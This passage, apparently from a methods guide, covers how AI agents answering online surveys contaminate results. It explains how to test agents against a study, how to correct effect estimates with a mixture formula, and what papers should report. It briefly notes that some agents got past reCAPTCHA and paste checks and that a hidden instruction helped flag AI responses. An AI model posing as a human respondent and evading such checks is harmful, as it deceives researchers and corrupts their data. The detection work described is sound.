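Worst-case bounds can also be too wide to be useful. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people invited had responded. With no assumptions about everyone else, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. To narrow such a range, researchers need evidence about how much the unseen answers are likely to differ from the ones they have. In a poll, they can get this evidence by following up with people who didn't respond. For machine-written answers, they can generate some and see how much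 those differ.

### Running survey agents through the questionnaire

The −4.4 points above would require every contaminated response in the chatbot group to agree with the statement and every one in the control group to disagree. Real agents' answers are unlikely to differ so completely between groups. To find out how agents answer, a researcher can run several through a private copy of the study, randomly assigning them to the same groups as the participants.

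Rilla and colleagues provide a model for this. They gave nine agents a survey about AI that 3,242 people had already taken, and assigned each run an invented age and gender. Three agents ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. A typical run took about one to ten minutes. Because the survey had no experimental groups, it can show how agents' answers differ from people's but not how an agent reacts to a treatment.

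The researcher should leave the study's safeguards on during this test, because only the answers from agents that get past them matter. Google's reCAPTCHA flagged two of the nine agents in every run, and two others tried to paste text in every run. A study that used reCAPTCHA and checked for paste attempts would mainly have to worry about the other five, which all used the same free browser extension.

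The next step is to calculate the machine effect, which is the difference between the agents' answers in the two groups. Rearranging the mixture formula then gives the effect among people:

human effect = (observed effect − p × machine effect) / (1 − p)

The human effect reaches zero when p equals the observed effect divided by the machine effect. The table shows this threshold for an observed effect of 6 points.

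| Machine effect | Human effect if 10% of responses are contaminated | Contamination that would reduce the human effect to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.7 points | None |
| 10 points | 5.6 points | 60% |
| 34 points | 2.9 points | 17.6% |
| 60 points | 0 points | 10% |
| 100 points | −4.4 points | 6% |

The 34-point row uses the gap that Westwood's agent produced in the military strike experiment. The last row shows the worst case from the bounds.

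An effect can also become too small to matter before it reaches zero. If the researcher would consider anything under 2 points unimportant, the threshold in the 34-point row is (6 − 2) / (34 − 2) = 12.5%. The machine effect also has a margin of error. With 150 runs in each group, a gap like Westwood's could be about 10 points larger or smaller, so the 17.6% could be between about 14% and 25%.

This calculation assumes equal contamination in both groups. To compare heavy and light AI users, the researcher should correct each group separately and try different contamination rates for each. In the earlier imaginary survey, the two groups reported a belief at rates of 18% and 10.8%. Correcting for contamination of 20% and 2% respectively, with half the machine answers endorsing the belief, gives 10% for both groups. A researcher who assumed the average contamination rate of 6.5% for both would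 still find a gap of 7.7 points.

### Other people's agents

A researcher's agents may not answer like the ones in the data, because participants could be using different models with different instructions. Hoq and Weninger found that the size of an effect depends on the model. Instructions also matter. Rilla and colleagues gave their agents detailed instructions to stay in character, but they cite earlier research suggesting that people who use AI for surveys rarely write such prompts.

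Agents with invented profiles may also caricature the people they represent. *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI-generated respondents in Pew's experiments exaggerated differences between demographic groups, and that nearly all of them gave the same answer to some questions. An agent told to answer as a heavy AI user might similarly exaggerate how such users think.

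The objection is a good reason not to publish an estimate corrected with one agent's answers as the result. It matters less for a sensitivity analysis, in which the researcher can try many agents and report the threshold for the one that most weakens the conclusion. These should include different models, with and without an invented profile, and some runs in which a person pastes the questions into an ordinary chatbot. If even the worst of them would need to supply 18% of the responses to overturn the finding, and the best evidence for that kind of panel suggests that a few percent are machine-written, the finding is fairly safe.

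The study's own flagged responses are also useful evidence, because they come from the tools participants actually used. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, the use of AI in surveys was rated as more ethical in responses that failed an AI test (2.47 on average) than in the others (1.04). If 3% of the responses that passed were undetected AI with the same average rating as the flagged ones, the true human average would be 1.00, a trivial change. Undetected AI responses may differ from detected ones, but similar thresholds from the flagged responses and the researcher's own agents would be reassuring. If the thresholds differ widely, the researcher can use the worst-case bounds, which don't depend on how any agent answers.

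The researcher should run the test at about the same time as the survey, because its results soon go out of date. Agents that cost several dollars per survey this year may be free next year, and new models may answer differently.

### What a paper should report

Rilla and colleagues call for standard procedures for identifying and reporting responses that AI has affected. Until researchers agree on standards, a paper should at least give readers enough information to redo the calculations above.

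Studies should report how the total of flagged responses grows with each added test, as Zhang and colleagues do. On Mechanical Turk, typing patterns alone flagged 37% of responses, and the other four tests raised the total only to 41%. On Prolific, typing patterns flagged 1.5%, and adding a hidden instruction accounted for more than half of the final 6%. Typing patterns flagged none of the people tested in person, so a reader who wants to avoid false positives can use the 1.5% figure for Prolific.

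Studies should report their results both with and without flagged responses, even if the two sets agree. If they differ, the gap may come from removing machine-written responses or from removing real people's responses, and readers need the false positive rates of the flagging methods to judge which is more likely.

| What to report | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Source of the evidence | Platform or forum, dates, how people joined and what they earned; for posts, how the researcher chose the accounts |
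| Safeguards | Identity checks, requests not to use AI, paste blocking and logging, and whether each check came before or after the treatment |
| Number flagged by each method | Counts for each experimental group, the overlap between methods, and error rates with the kind of text or people used to measure them |
| Results with and without flagged responses | Effect sizes and margins of error for both versions, with the removal rules set in advance |
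| Contamination rate that would overturn the finding | The worst-case rate and the rate for the most damaging agent tested, with the models, prompts, dates and answers |
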